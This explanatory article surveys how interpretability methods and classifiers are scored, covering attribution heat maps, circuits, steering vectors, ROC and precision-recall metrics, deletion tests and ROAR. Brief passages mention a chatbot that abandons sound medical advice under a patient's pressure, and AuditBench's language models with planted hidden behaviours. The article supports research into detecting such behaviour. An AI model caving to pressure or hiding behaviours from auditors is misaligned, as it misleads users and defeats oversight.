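# Task-Specific Evaluation Metrics for Interpretability Methods

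## Interpretability methods, their uses and how they are scored

Interpretability research tries to find out how a trained AI model works or why it gave a particular output. An interpretability method is any procedure that produces a claim about either, such as that one word in a film review led a classifier to label it "negative", or that a certain group of components inside a language model does its addition. Researchers have proposed many methods and nearly as many ways to score them.

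Most of the methods apply to neural networks, the type of model behind current language models and image classifiers. A neural network turns input numbers into output numbers. The input represents an image (the brightness of each pixel) or a text (a code for each token, which is a word or part of one). Each layer of the network multiplies and adds the numbers it receives, using weights set during training. A unit inside the network is often called a neuron, and the number it produces for a given input is its activation. The output is the last set of numbers, such as a score for each possible diagnosis or a probability for each possible next token.

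Anyone who has a model's files can print every weight and activation, but the numbers are hard to interpret because nobody chose them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

### What each kind of method delivers

Feature attribution scores each part of an input for its influence on the output, usually producing a heat map over pixels or words. One simple version computes a gradient, which measures how much a slight change in a given pixel would change the output. Practitioners mostly use these methods. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners and found that 70.6% had used feature attribution in a recent project. A heat map shows which parts of the input influenced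 the output, but not how the model processed them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives this limit as a reason not to rely on attribution alone in safety work.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict a property, such as whether a word is a noun. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations carry that information, but the model may not use it.

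A neuron description is a sentence in ordinary language about what makes a neuron activate. A person or a language model writes it, typically after looking at the inputs that activate the neuron most. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so no short sentence can describe them accurately. To address this, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which is a second network, represents the first network's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature will stand for one thing. The result is a dictionary of often thousands of features, each of which still needs a description.

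A circuit is a subset of a model's components that a researcher claims carries out a particular behaviour. Much work on circuits uses sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which a competent language model completes with "Mary". The circuit for this task is a list of components and connections that supposedly explain how the model chooses the right name.

Steering vectors change a model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues illustrate them with an imagined medical chatbot that advises a patient who has passed out to go to hospital, then gives way when the patient objects that it is probably just stress. To counter this, a developer writes pairs of texts, one standing by an assessment under pressure and the other giving in, runs the model on both and records the activations at a chosen layer. The steering vector is the average difference between the paired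 activations. Adding it to the activations while the model generates text should make the chatbot keep to its advice. The method yields both a change in behaviour and a claim that this direction among the activations represents firmness under pressure and not, say, a curt tone.

### What people use the methods for

The end use of a method is the decision or action someone uses it for. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, which let respondents choose several goals, 58.8% wanted to understand patterns in data, 58.8% to enhance trust and 52.9% to debug a model; only 8.8% mentioned compliance with regulations. Sharkey and colleagues, who write about the internals of large models, give a rather different list, including monitoring for dangerous behaviour, editing a model and predicting its behaviour in untested situations. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a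 Form of Evaluation*, want interpretability to catch models that produce good outputs by faulty means. Most of these purposes fit under seven headings.

| End use | What the user asks | What a wrong answer costs |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining a prediction | Which parts of this input led to this output? | A refused loan applicant changes something that had no bearing on the refusal |
| Describing a component | What does this neuron or feature respond to? | Every later analysis that relies on the label inherits the mistake |
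| Locating a mechanism | Which components compute this behaviour? | An edit goes to the wrong place, and the behaviour survives by a route nobody found |
| Changing behaviour | Can we get less of this without breaking something else? | The model gets worse at other tasks, or the old behaviour returns on new inputs |
| Detecting a known problem | Is it happening in this case? | A miss lets harm through; a false alarm blocks a harmless user |
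| Finding an unknown problem | Is anything wrong that we have not thought to test for? | A developer releases a flawed model with a clean report |
| Supporting a decision | Should I rely on this output? | Someone follows bad advice or throws out good advice |

The consequences of errors differ in kind as well as in size. A monitor for a known problem can raise false alarms or miss real cases, and people who build classifiers measure these failures separately, using precision (the share of flagged cases that are truly positive) and recall (the share of truly positive cases that the classifier flags). A wrong neuron label has no effect until someone relies on it. The same method can also have several uses. For example, people use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for description, steering and detection.

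### Method, metric and benchmark

A metric is a rule that turns a method's output into a number meant to measure its quality, and the same output can be scored with several metrics. Suppose a method describes a neuron as responding to words about ships. *Circuit Insights* (2025) lists several families of metric for such a description. One checks how well the description predicts the neuron's activations on various texts. Another has a language model judge how related a text is to the description, often on a scale from 0 to 3, and compares that rating with the activations. In a third, researchers artificially increase the neuron's activation and ask the judge whether the model's writing now mentions ships. The description could score well on the first two and badly on the third, because a neuron's effect on the writing may not match the text that activates it.

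*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) adopts an earlier definition of a benchmark as a combination of test datasets and metrics that a research community shares as a basis for comparison. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is an example from interpretability. It fixes four tasks (the Mary-and-John sentences, arithmetic and two sets of multiple-choice questions), five models and the metrics, and it ranks submissions on two public leaderboards using test data that the submitters never see. *MIB* acknowledges that choosing a benchmark amounts to a claim about what a field should care about.

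Mixing up the three leads to bad comparisons. Barez and colleagues observe that researchers score SAEs by how accurately and sparsely they reconstruct activations, circuits by how much of a behaviour they recover, and steering vectors by how far behaviour shifts, even though all three can steer a model. A good reconstruction score is therefore no reason to prefer an SAE to a steering vector for steering. They propose evaluating every method on five dimensions: whether its scores match real causal effects, how much of the behaviour it covers, how stable the result is across reruns, whether the components are necessary and sufficient, and whether people can use the explanation. They adapt the tests to each method, checking steering vectors for side effects and SAEs for agreement across random seeds.

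### Why there is seldom an answer key

Explanations are harder to score than image classifications, which a person can in principle check by looking at the photograph. According to the textbook chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, real-world data contain no ground truth for explanations, and only simulation can supply something like it. People cannot fill this gap by labelling explanations as right or wrong. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that if people understood the model well enough to do that, they would not need the explanation. Human labels also reflect ideas about how the model ought to reason, which does not help when the model has made a mistake.

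A network's behaviour may not have a single correct explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) studied networks trained on simple logical functions and small enough for the researchers to enumerate every candidate explanation. Several different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit admitted several interpretations. These networks were tiny, so the result does not settle how many explanations would fit a large model's behaviour. Still, marking a circuit down for differing from a reference circuit is unreliable unless someone has ruled out the alternatives.

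When researchers don't know the correct explanation of a model's behaviour, one substitute is to test methods on models with a planted answer. They compile a short program into a network's weights, or train a network so that it has to implement a chosen mechanism. Mueller and colleagues trained a model with a known circuit for the Mary-and-John task. Because they knew which connections belonged to the circuit, they could treat a circuit-finding method as a classifier of connections and report its AUC, which summarises how well it ranks true connections above false ones. *AuditBench* (2026) plants behaviours instead of circuits, and contains 56 language models with hidden behaviours for an investigator to uncover. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) tests nine heat-map-style explanation methods against constructed answers. It criticises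 ordinary testing because explanations can contradict each other and still get similar scores for fidelity, which is how closely an explanation reproduces the model's predictions.

Test-makers can only plant mechanisms they have thought of, but ordinary training may produce mechanisms that nobody would think of. A method's score also depends partly on how the test-makers planted the behaviour. In AuditBench, models that learned a behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations of it.

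Another substitute is to intervene on the model itself. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a model that reads "the capital of France is". Researchers take activations from a run on "the capital of Italy is", patch them in at one component, and see whether the answer moves from Paris to Rome. If it does, that component carries the difference between the two prompts. The test is blind to what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. Barez and colleagues turn the idea into two scores for a set of components:

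necessity = 1 − (performance with the set replaced) / (performance of the intact model)

sufficiency = (performance with everything else replaced) / (performance of the intact model)

Suppose a model gets 90% of the Mary-and-John sentences right, 18% when researchers replace the activations of a proposed circuit, and 45% when they keep the circuit and replace the rest. Necessity is then 0.8, because replacing the circuit removes 80% of the model's accuracy, and sufficiency is 0.5, because the circuit alone preserves half of it. Unlike human labels, these scores are evidence about the model, but they also depend on the replacement values. Zeros or random noise can push a network into states it would never reach by itself, so Mueller and colleagues take their replacement values from runs on other real inputs.

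The remaining substitute is success at the end use. If a description of a model's internals lets someone repair the model, the description presumably has some value. Sharkey and colleagues also ask that the method beat sensible alternatives on tasks its inventors did not choose to suit it. Even a fair win leaves a question open, which an example from Jacovi and Goldberg illustrates.

They imagine a system that highlights words in a text to explain a model's answers. When the answer is correct, it highlights random content words. When the answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users will trust the sensible-looking highlights, distrust the silly ones, and make better decisions as a result. Yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects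 the model's reasoning, and here plausibility did all the work. (How the system could know which answers are wrong is beside the point; any correlation between nice-looking explanations and correct answers would have some of the same effect.)

Whether an explanation's lack of faithfulness matters depends on its use. Moshkovitz and colleagues allow that someone who only wants to know whether to rely on an output may not need a faithful explanation. A judge who takes the highlights as the reasons behind a prediction that a defendant will reoffend does need one, and a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. Jacovi and Goldberg want a graded measure that shows when a method is faithful enough for a given model and task, since any explanation simplifies and so will deviate from the model somewhere.

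### Real users, simplified tasks and computed proxies

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) introduced the standard way of sorting these evaluations, which has three levels based on who takes part and how realistic the task is.

Application-grounded evaluation has real users perform the real task. For software that marks fractures on X-rays, researchers would measure how well radiologists read the images when using the software and its explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a baseline, which is how much explanations written by other people would have helped. This level of evaluation tests whether the system serves its purpose, but it is slow and expensive.

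Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task so that laypeople can do it. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation, or work out what change to the input would change the output.

Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people. Researchers instead compute a proxy for success at the end use that is easier to measure. For instance, if earlier studies have shown that users understand decision trees, researchers can score a tree by its depth, with shallower trees scoring better. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this level most appropriate once someone has validated the type of model with people, but they also allow it for immature methods and when experiments on people would be unethical.

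Research has still leaned heavily on computed scores. Moshkovitz and colleagues examined 617 explainability papers from three large machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found that 56% claimed to test faithfulness and 11% included a user study. These figures are rough because a language model read the papers, and the researchers checked only 25 of its answers by hand, agreeing with 88% of them. The figures also leave out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. In the same team's survey of practitioners, only 35.3% had used quantitative metrics, and 44.1% did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to treat every computed metric as a hypothesis and test it against people's performance on a named task.

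The taxonomy is dated in assuming that a person reads the explanation, since steering vectors are used without anyone reading them. If a developer wants the medical chatbot to stop giving way, measuring how much less often it gives way in realistic conversations is close to testing the end use, even though no person takes part. In AuditBench, a software agent uses the tools. Tools that did well when tested alone often failed to help the agent find the hidden behaviour, so the known gap between proxy tests and real applications can occur even when no human is involved.

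Doshi-Velez and Kim also asked, "do all applications have the same interpretability needs?", which their three levels do not answer. They suspected that needs depend on a few factors. One is whether the user wants the reasons for one decision, like a loan applicant, or the general pattern, like an astronomer. Another is time, since a doctor at the bedside has moments to take in an explanation and a scientist with a large biological dataset has days. A third is expertise, since experts may prefer a bigger, more detailed model that confirms what they know. To test whether needs differ, they proposed a matrix with real tasks as rows and methods as columns, where each cell records how well the method served the task. If needs were the same everywhere, every row would rank the methods in the same order, and one well-chosen score would be enough. They expected the matrix to be expensive because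 every cell requires a trial in a real application, so they suggested first testing their guesses on simulated tasks with laypeople.

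## Why classifiers are judged by several metrics, and how far the comparison holds

A classifier sorts cases into classes, such as card payments into fraudulent and legitimate ones. Comparisons of classifiers have long shown that the best choice can depend on the use, and Doshi-Velez and Kim suspected the same of interpretability methods. Classifiers are much easier to compare, though, because their predictions can usually be checked against known correct answers.

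### Four counts and the metrics built on them

Take two classes, and call the one that someone is looking for positive. A true positive (TP) is a positive case that the classifier flags, and a false negative (FN) is a positive case that it misses. A false positive (FP) is a false alarm, and a true negative (TN) is a negative case that the classifier leaves alone. The table of these four counts is the confusion matrix, and the basic metrics are ratios of its entries:

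accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose there are 10,000 cases, 100 of them positive. Classifier A flags nothing, B flags 300 cases and catches 90 of the positives, and C flags 40 and catches 36.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 0 | 90 | 36 |
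| False positives | 0 | 210 | 4 |
| False negatives | 100 | 10 | 64 |
| True negatives | 9,900 | 9,690 | 9,896 |
| Accuracy | 99% | 97.8% | 99.32% |
| Precision | 0 by convention | 30% | 90% |
| Recall | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| False-positive rate | 0% | 2.12% | 0.04% |
| F1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.51 |

By accuracy, the classifier that does nothing beats the one that finds nine positives in ten. Negatives make up 99% of the cases, so accuracy is mostly a measure of how a classifier treats negatives. Precision and recall each have a loophole too, as Potts, in *Methods and metrics*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, points out. A classifier can reach high precision by flagging very rarely, and it can reach full recall by flagging everything. (A's precision is strictly zero divided by zero, which Potts sets to zero.)

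F1 closes both loopholes by combining the two, and it stays nearer to the lower one. But it also fixes how much each of them counts. The general form is

Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

where a β above 1 gives recall more weight. With β = 1, C beats B by 0.51 to 0.45. With β = 2, B beats C by 0.64 to 0.41. Nothing in the data determines which β is right.

Many classifiers produce a score for each case, and someone then picks a threshold above which a case counts as flagged. A, B and C could even be one model at three thresholds. To judge the scores without settling on a threshold, researchers plot recall against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. This is the ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic"), and AUC is the area under it:

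AUC = ∫ recall d(false-positive rate) = the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one

Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If A, B and C were settings of one model, straight lines through their three points would give that model an AUC of about 0.94. The figure describes the ranking and is no help in choosing among the three settings. AUPRC is the corresponding area when precision is plotted against recall:

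AUPRC = ∫ precision d(recall)

A random ranking has an AUPRC of about the share of positives, which is 0.01 here.

### What the errors cost

Someone who knows what each error costs can rank the three classifiers directly. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, give the expected cost per case as

(share of positives) × (1 − recall) × (cost of a miss) + (share of negatives) × (false-positive rate) × (cost of a false alarm)

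In a screening test for a serious disease, a miss might carry a penalty of 50 and a false alarm, which leads only to a second test, a penalty of 1. Over the 10,000 cases, the total penalty is then 5,000 for A, 710 for B and 3,204 for C, so B is best by a wide margin. In a spam filter, a miss is a nuisance, but a false alarm can lose an important email. With penalties of 1 per miss and 5 per false alarm, the totals are 100 for A, 1,060 for B and 84 for C. C is now best, and B is about ten times worse than having no filter.

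The better choice switches between B and C when a miss is about 3.8 times as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm is worse than nine misses, flagging nothing is better than using A. Each of the three is therefore the best choice in some situations, and a single number is enough to choose between them when people know the share of positives and how bad each error is. People use several metrics largely because they seldom know how bad each error is, or because this and the share of positives change after they have built the system.

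### How the metrics accumulated

Precision and recall came into machine learning from library science, and ROC analysis came from signal detection theory by way of medical diagnosis. They did not come after accuracy as improved replacements for it.

*On the history of evaluation in IR* (Robertson, 2008) traces the experimental tradition in information retrieval to Cyril Cleverdon, the librarian of the College of Aeronautics at Cranfield in England. Cleverdon's tests ran from 1958 to 1966 and used card indexes rather than computers. The first project compared four indexing schemes, each searched by its own experts. The organisers got each test question by asking a document's author what question had prompted the work, and a search succeeded if it found that document. Critics objected that this measured only recall. A search that returned half the library would have counted as a success if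 it included the right paper. For the second project, the organisers removed the source documents and had a judge decide which of the remaining ones were relevant to each question, so they could measure precision as well. Accuracy would have been useless because nearly every document in a library is irrelevant to any given question.

In machine learning, Provost, Fawcett and Kohavi (1998) later argued against relying on accuracy in *The Case Against Accuracy Estimation for Comparing Induction Algorithms*. They objected partly because one class may be rare. If negatives outnumber positives by 999 to 1, an example from Provost and Fawcett's later paper, always answering "negative" gives 99.9% accuracy, which a learning algorithm may struggle to beat. They also objected that accuracy ignores how serious each kind of error is, so mistaking a poisonous mushroom for an edible one counts the same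 as throwing away an edible one. They recommended ROC curves, which show performance separately from class sizes and the seriousness of errors.

If one classifier had the highest curve everywhere, the choice of metric would hardly matter, but that turned out to be rare. The 1998 study found that a single classifier dominated on only one of ten standard datasets. Provost and Fawcett also reanalysed an earlier comparison of six learning algorithms on six medical datasets and found no dominating classifier.

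Two classifiers whose ROC curves cross can have the same AUC even though they suit different uses. Provost and Fawcett imagine two rankings of 100 cases, half of them positive. One puts 20 positives at the top, the other puts 20 negatives at the bottom, and both order the remaining cases at random. Both have an AUC of 0.7, but the first is better for someone who will act on fewer than 50 cases, and the second for someone who will act on more.

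ROC curves can also make a classifier look too good when positives are very rare. B's 210 false alarms are only 2.12% of the negatives, which looks excellent on a ROC plot, but they are 70% of what B flags. Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, recommended looking at precision and recall in such cases. They showed that the area under the ROC curve (AUC) and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) can rank classifiers in opposite order. In their example, with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives, one classifier has an AUC of 0.813 and an AUPRC of 0.514, while the other has an AUC of 0.875 and an AUPRC of 0.038. The first has the higher AUPRC because it puts over half of the positives near the very top of its list, and AUPRC depends heavily on that part of the list. They also proved that if one curve dominates another on a ROC plot,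 it also dominates on a precision-recall plot, so the two areas can disagree only when the curves cross.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that rarity of positives alone does not make AUPRC the better metric, although many people took that rule from this line of work. They also argue that AUPRC can unduly favour improvements for subpopulations in which positives are more common. A hospital that chose its model by AUPRC might then get one that improved mainly for the patient groups with the highest disease rates.

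Hand's *Measuring classifier performance* (2009) makes a deeper objection to AUC. For any ratio between the costs of the two kinds of error, there is a threshold that minimises a classifier's loss. Someone unsure of the ratio could take a weighted average of these minimum losses over the plausible ratios. Hand shows that AUC is equivalent to such an average, but with weights that depend on how the classifier's own scores are distributed. Two classifiers therefore get different weights, as if a missed tumour were more serious when one of them missed it. Hand's alternative, the H measure, uses the same weights for every classifier. *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, by Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri, defends AUC against this objection. The dispute is about AUC as an average over decisions. It doesn't affect the reading of AUC as the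 probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

Robustness tests changed the data and left the formula mostly alone. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and damaged them in 15 ways, such as fog, motion blur and pixelation, at five levels of severity. For each type of damage they computed

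corruption error = (sum of the classifier's error rates over the five levels) / (the same sum for AlexNet)

and averaged over the 15 types. AlexNet, an older network, scores 100% by construction. On clean photographs the network VGG-19 made fewer errors than ResNet-18, 27.6% against 30.2%. On damaged ones it did worse, with a mean corruption error of 88.9% against 84.7%. Hendrycks and Dietterich also measured how much each network declined from its own clean error, and found negligible improvement between AlexNet and the far more accurate ResNets.

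Even so, accuracy remained a common metric. Davis and Goadrich wrote in 2006 that research had moved away from simply reporting accuracy, but in 2019 Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote that most classifiers are judged by it. There are decent reasons to use it. If both kinds of error cost the same, the most accurate classifier also has the lowest expected cost. *ROC vs. Accuracy vs. AROC*, a blog post (AROC is another name for AUC), adds that a classifier ultimately makes decisions, which accuracy measures directly, and that accuracy extends easily to many classes, while ROC curves become problematic at three.

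With more than two classes, accuracy can still be high when a classifier does badly on the rare ones. Potts gives an example with 1,270 cases, of which 125 are positive, 35 negative and 1,110 neutral. The classifier's accuracy is 81%, but its F1 averages only 0.43 over the three classes. Answering "neutral" every time would have raised the accuracy to 87%.

### What carries over to interpretability

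Some interpretability methods are classifiers, so everything above applies to them directly. Suppose a network has 10,000 connections and researchers have planted a circuit that uses 100 of them. If A, B and C are three methods for finding that circuit, the same table can describe their results. The method that finds no circuit classifies 99% of the connections correctly. Someone who wants to remove the circuit's behaviour may prefer B, since the behaviour could survive through any connection the method missed. Someone who has to spend a day studying each connection the method finds by hand may well prefer C. Researchers also score neuron descriptions by precision and recall, and probes by recall at a fixed false-positive rate.

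The rarity of positives matters as much here as in fraud detection. With its recall and false-positive rate unchanged, B has a precision of 98% on a balanced set, half positive and half negative, but only 4% when one case in a thousand is positive. Anyone who tests a monitor for rare misbehaviour on a balanced set should expect a similar drop in precision when it is deployed, even if those two rates stay the same.

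Often it will not work as well, because the inputs change too. The damaged photographs showed that a ranking on familiar data may not hold on unfamiliar data, and there is no obvious reason why explanations would be different. Testing for stability alone can also mislead. In a second benchmark, Hendrycks and Dietterich altered photographs very slightly, frame by frame, and counted how often the classifier's answer changed. This "flip probability" needs no labels, but a classifier that gave every photograph the same answer would get a perfect score. In a similar test of explanations, a method that always produced the same heat map would also get a perfect score.

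### Where the comparison breaks down

Accuracy, precision, recall and F1 are all computed from the same four counts, and AUC and AUPRC use those counts at many thresholds. Anyone with the predictions and the labels can compute all six. When two of these metrics rank B and C differently, it is because they weight the types of error differently.

Because the metrics share this basis, researchers can rule out some classifiers before choosing a metric. Suppose classifier D flags 400 cases and catches 80. It has lower recall than B and more false alarms, so no weighting of the two kinds of error can make it the better classifier. Provost and Fawcett prove a general version of this for any metric that depends only on recall and the false-positive rate, and never gets worse as recall rises or false alarms fall. The best score on such a metric lies on the outer boundary of the ROC plot, so researchers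 can discard the classifiers inside it.

Interpretability has no general counterpart to this. Three researchers might test the same heat map over an X-ray in different ways. One blanks out the highlighted pixels and checks whether the model's diagnosis changes. Another shows the map to volunteers and asks them to predict the diagnosis. A third gives it to radiologists and counts their mistakes. These tests compare the explanation with the model, with a person's understanding and with an outcome, and no formula converts one result into another. A map may do badly on the first test and still do well on the third, as Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary highlighter did, so a poor score on one test doesn't justify discarding a method for all uses.

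Hand's point about rulers also applies here. Adapting the tests to each kind of method, as Barez and colleagues propose, is a sensible way to find a method's weaknesses. But it cannot show whether a steering vector is better than an SAE, because it gives each a different test.

The contrast is one of degree, because labels can also be matters of opinion. In the second Cranfield project, a single judge decided what was relevant to each question, and nobody tried to get judges to agree. A study of the medical search service Medlars, completed in 1968, instead had the medical researchers who had requested the searches judge the results, which Robertson describes as judgements in relation to real information needs. Still, a fixed set of judgements lets everyone score every search system on the same terms. If a bank changes its estimate of what a missed fraud costs, it can rerank its classifiers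 from stored predictions in minutes. But a hospital that has tested heat maps by blanking out pixels must recruit radiologists to find out whether the maps help them.

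## Identifying which inputs mattered for a prediction

A developer who wants to know why a network labelled a chest X-ray "pneumonia" can run several feature attribution methods and get a different heat map from each. Because there is usually no correct map to compare them with, researchers check them against the network's behaviour when pixels are removed, the accuracy of a retrained network, an outline drawn by a doctor, or the map for a network with scrambled weights.

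Some attribution methods, such as the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, use only the model's behavior near the input. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and LIME runs the model on altered copies and fits a linear model to the outputs. Other methods compare the input with a reference, such as an all-black image or a sample of the training data. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a straight line from the reference to the input. SHAP switches features from their reference values to their actual ones and averages each feature's effect over the possible combinations of the others. Grad-CAM, for image networks, builds a coarse map from a late layer's activations.

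### Deletion and insertion

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed two metrics that researchers still use. To compute one of them, deletion, researchers remove pixels starting with those an importance map ranks highest, and record the model's probability for its original answer at each step. The score is the area under the curve of probability against the share of pixels removed. If the map gives high ranks to the pixels the model relies on, the probability drops early and the area is small.

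Suppose the probability of pneumonia starts at 0.9 and ends at 0.1. One map's ordering brings it down to 0.3 by the halfway point, and another's only to 0.8. Straight lines between these points give areas of 0.4 and 0.65, so the first map wins. For insertion, the researchers start from an empty image and add pixels in the same order, and a large area is good. (Papers call both areas "AUC", but they have nothing to do with ranking positive cases above negative ones.)

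Neither metric needs human judges, which Petsiuk and colleagues counted as an advantage. But a half-erased X-ray looks unlike the training data, so the model's probability may fall because the image is strange rather than because the missing pixels mattered. The fill colour also matters. Healthy lungs look dark on an X-ray, so blacking out a pale patch may add evidence of health as well as remove evidence of disease.

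Insertion has this problem from its first step, because it starts from an image far from the real one. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) gives that as a reason to prefer deletion. It also finds that sharper maps score better on deletion, while more spread-out maps score better on insertion, where they bring in useful secondary detail.

That difference can change which method scores best. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) scored several methods on ImageNet photographs. RISE, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced along with the metrics, had the best insertion score, 0.50 against 0.28 for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer. LRP did better on deletion, where lower is better, with 0.014 against 0.044 for RISE. The scores varied widely from image to image, so these averages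 are a poor guide to any single map.

### Retraining after removal

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which retrains the network so that images with erased pixels resemble its training data. Researchers use an interpretability method to score the pixels in every image, replace the highest-scoring pixels with a constant value, train a new network on the altered images and measure its accuracy. They train five networks for each method and each share of pixels removed, because training results vary. If accuracy falls sharply, the method found pixels whose information was not available elsewhere in the image.

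Some popular methods do badly on this test. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With Integrated Gradients and a fast version of SHAP, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels had been removed.

However, ROAR measures the accuracy of a different network from the one the maps explain. If every pneumonia X-ray has the same watermark in two corners and the original network uses only the left one, a good attribution method highlights the left watermark. When ROAR removes that watermark, the new network learns to use the right one and is just as accurate, so the correct map gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until all the features that carry the same information are gone. ROAR is therefore better evidence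 about which parts of the data are informative than about which parts a particular network uses. It also scores a method as a whole, so users can't rely on it to judge a single map.

Smooth maps may also have an unfair advantage. In the CIFAR-10 test, Grad-CAM and another method with smooth maps did slightly better than the researchers' proposed method, but the difference disappeared when the researchers smoothed their own maps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps in both ROAR and a related metric, ROAD.

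### Infidelity and sensitivity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*, treat an attribution as a forecast. If a feature has a score of 0.5 per unit, then lowering it by one unit should lower the model's output by 0.5. Infidelity is the average squared error of such forecasts. In the notation of *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), it is

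infidelity = average over I of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

where x is the input, s is the model's score, φ is the list of attributions and I is the amount subtracted from each feature. Lower is better. The researcher has to choose which changes I to average over, and a tiny model shows how much depends on that. Let the model multiply two inputs, both equal to 1, so that its output is 1. The gradient gives each input a score of 1. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, with zero as the reference, give each a score of 0.5.

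| Change | Actual fall in output | Fall forecast by the gradient | Fall forecast by SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set one input to zero | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Set both inputs to zero | 1 | 2 | 1 |

If the researcher changes one input at a time, infidelity is 0 for the gradient and 0.25 for SHAP. If both inputs change together, it is 1 for the gradient and 0 for SHAP. Yeh and colleagues show that many existing methods each minimise infidelity for a particular choice of changes, so that choice can determine which method scores best. The changes tested should match those the user cares about.

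Their second metric, sensitivity, measures how much an attribution changes when the input changes slightly, and again lower is better. Like any test of stability, it means little by itself and needs to be read alongside infidelity. The right amount of smoothing can improve both metrics.

### Overlap with a region marked by people

When people have outlined the object or the tumour in an image, researchers can check whether the map highlights the outlined area. The Pointing Game measures how often a map's brightest pixel falls inside the outline. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the map's total brightness that falls inside it. These metrics are easy to understand, but like other metrics based on human labels, they can penalise a faithful map. If the network relies on a watermark outside the outline, a faithful map will highlight the watermark and score badly.

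Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, measured both localization and faithfulness on the same networks. They used 3,064 brain scans from 233 patients with three types of tumour. They trained one network in the ordinary way and another with an added reward for consistency, so that its Grad-CAM map for a flipped or cropped scan would match the flipped or cropped map of the original. Neither network was given the radiologists' outlines during training. The researchers repeated the comparison on five splits of the data, keeping each patient's scans together, and measured deletion, insertion and IROF, a metric that deletes whole regions of the image instead of single pixels.

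| Metric (mean ± standard deviation over five splits) | Ordinary training | With consistency reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing Game, higher is better | 27.24% ± 3.76 | 36.02% ± 4.00 |
| Relevance mass accuracy, higher is better | 11.17% ± 1.60 | 18.01% ± 2.70 |
| Insertion, higher is better | 0.73 ± 0.06 | 0.78 ± 0.07 |
| Deletion, lower is better | 0.36 ± 0.07 | 0.41 ± 0.07 |
| IROF, higher is better | 0.57 ± 0.04 | 0.57 ± 0.07 |

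Overlap with the tumours clearly improved. Insertion got better, deletion got worse and IROF stayed the same. The changes in insertion and deletion are smaller than their variation between splits, so they are weak evidence that the two metrics conflict, but the gain in overlap came with no consistent gain in faithfulness. The study used one dataset, one attribution method and one random seed. It also compared two networks, and a network that is less sensitive to missing pixels will have a worse deletion score under any map.

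The pituitary tumours show why a network can classify scans accurately even when its maps overlap little with the tumour. Both networks classified more than 94% of these scans correctly, but the map's brightest pixel fell inside the tumour less than 13% of the time. Earlier work had found that the tumour type in this dataset can be predicted from things outside the tumour, such as which slice of the brain someone chose to include. Akter and colleagues do not claim that their networks used such cues, but if the networks did, a map that missed the tumour could have correctly shown what they relied on.

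### Randomising the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two less demanding tests. A map meant to explain what a network has learned should change when that learning is removed. For a model that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the explanation. In the parameter test, researchers replace a trained network's weights with random ones, all at once, cumulatively through the layers, or one layer at a time, and compare the maps before and after. In the data test, they train a second network on the same training set with shuffled labels and compare its maps with those of the original. They assess similarity using rank correlation and measures of image structure.

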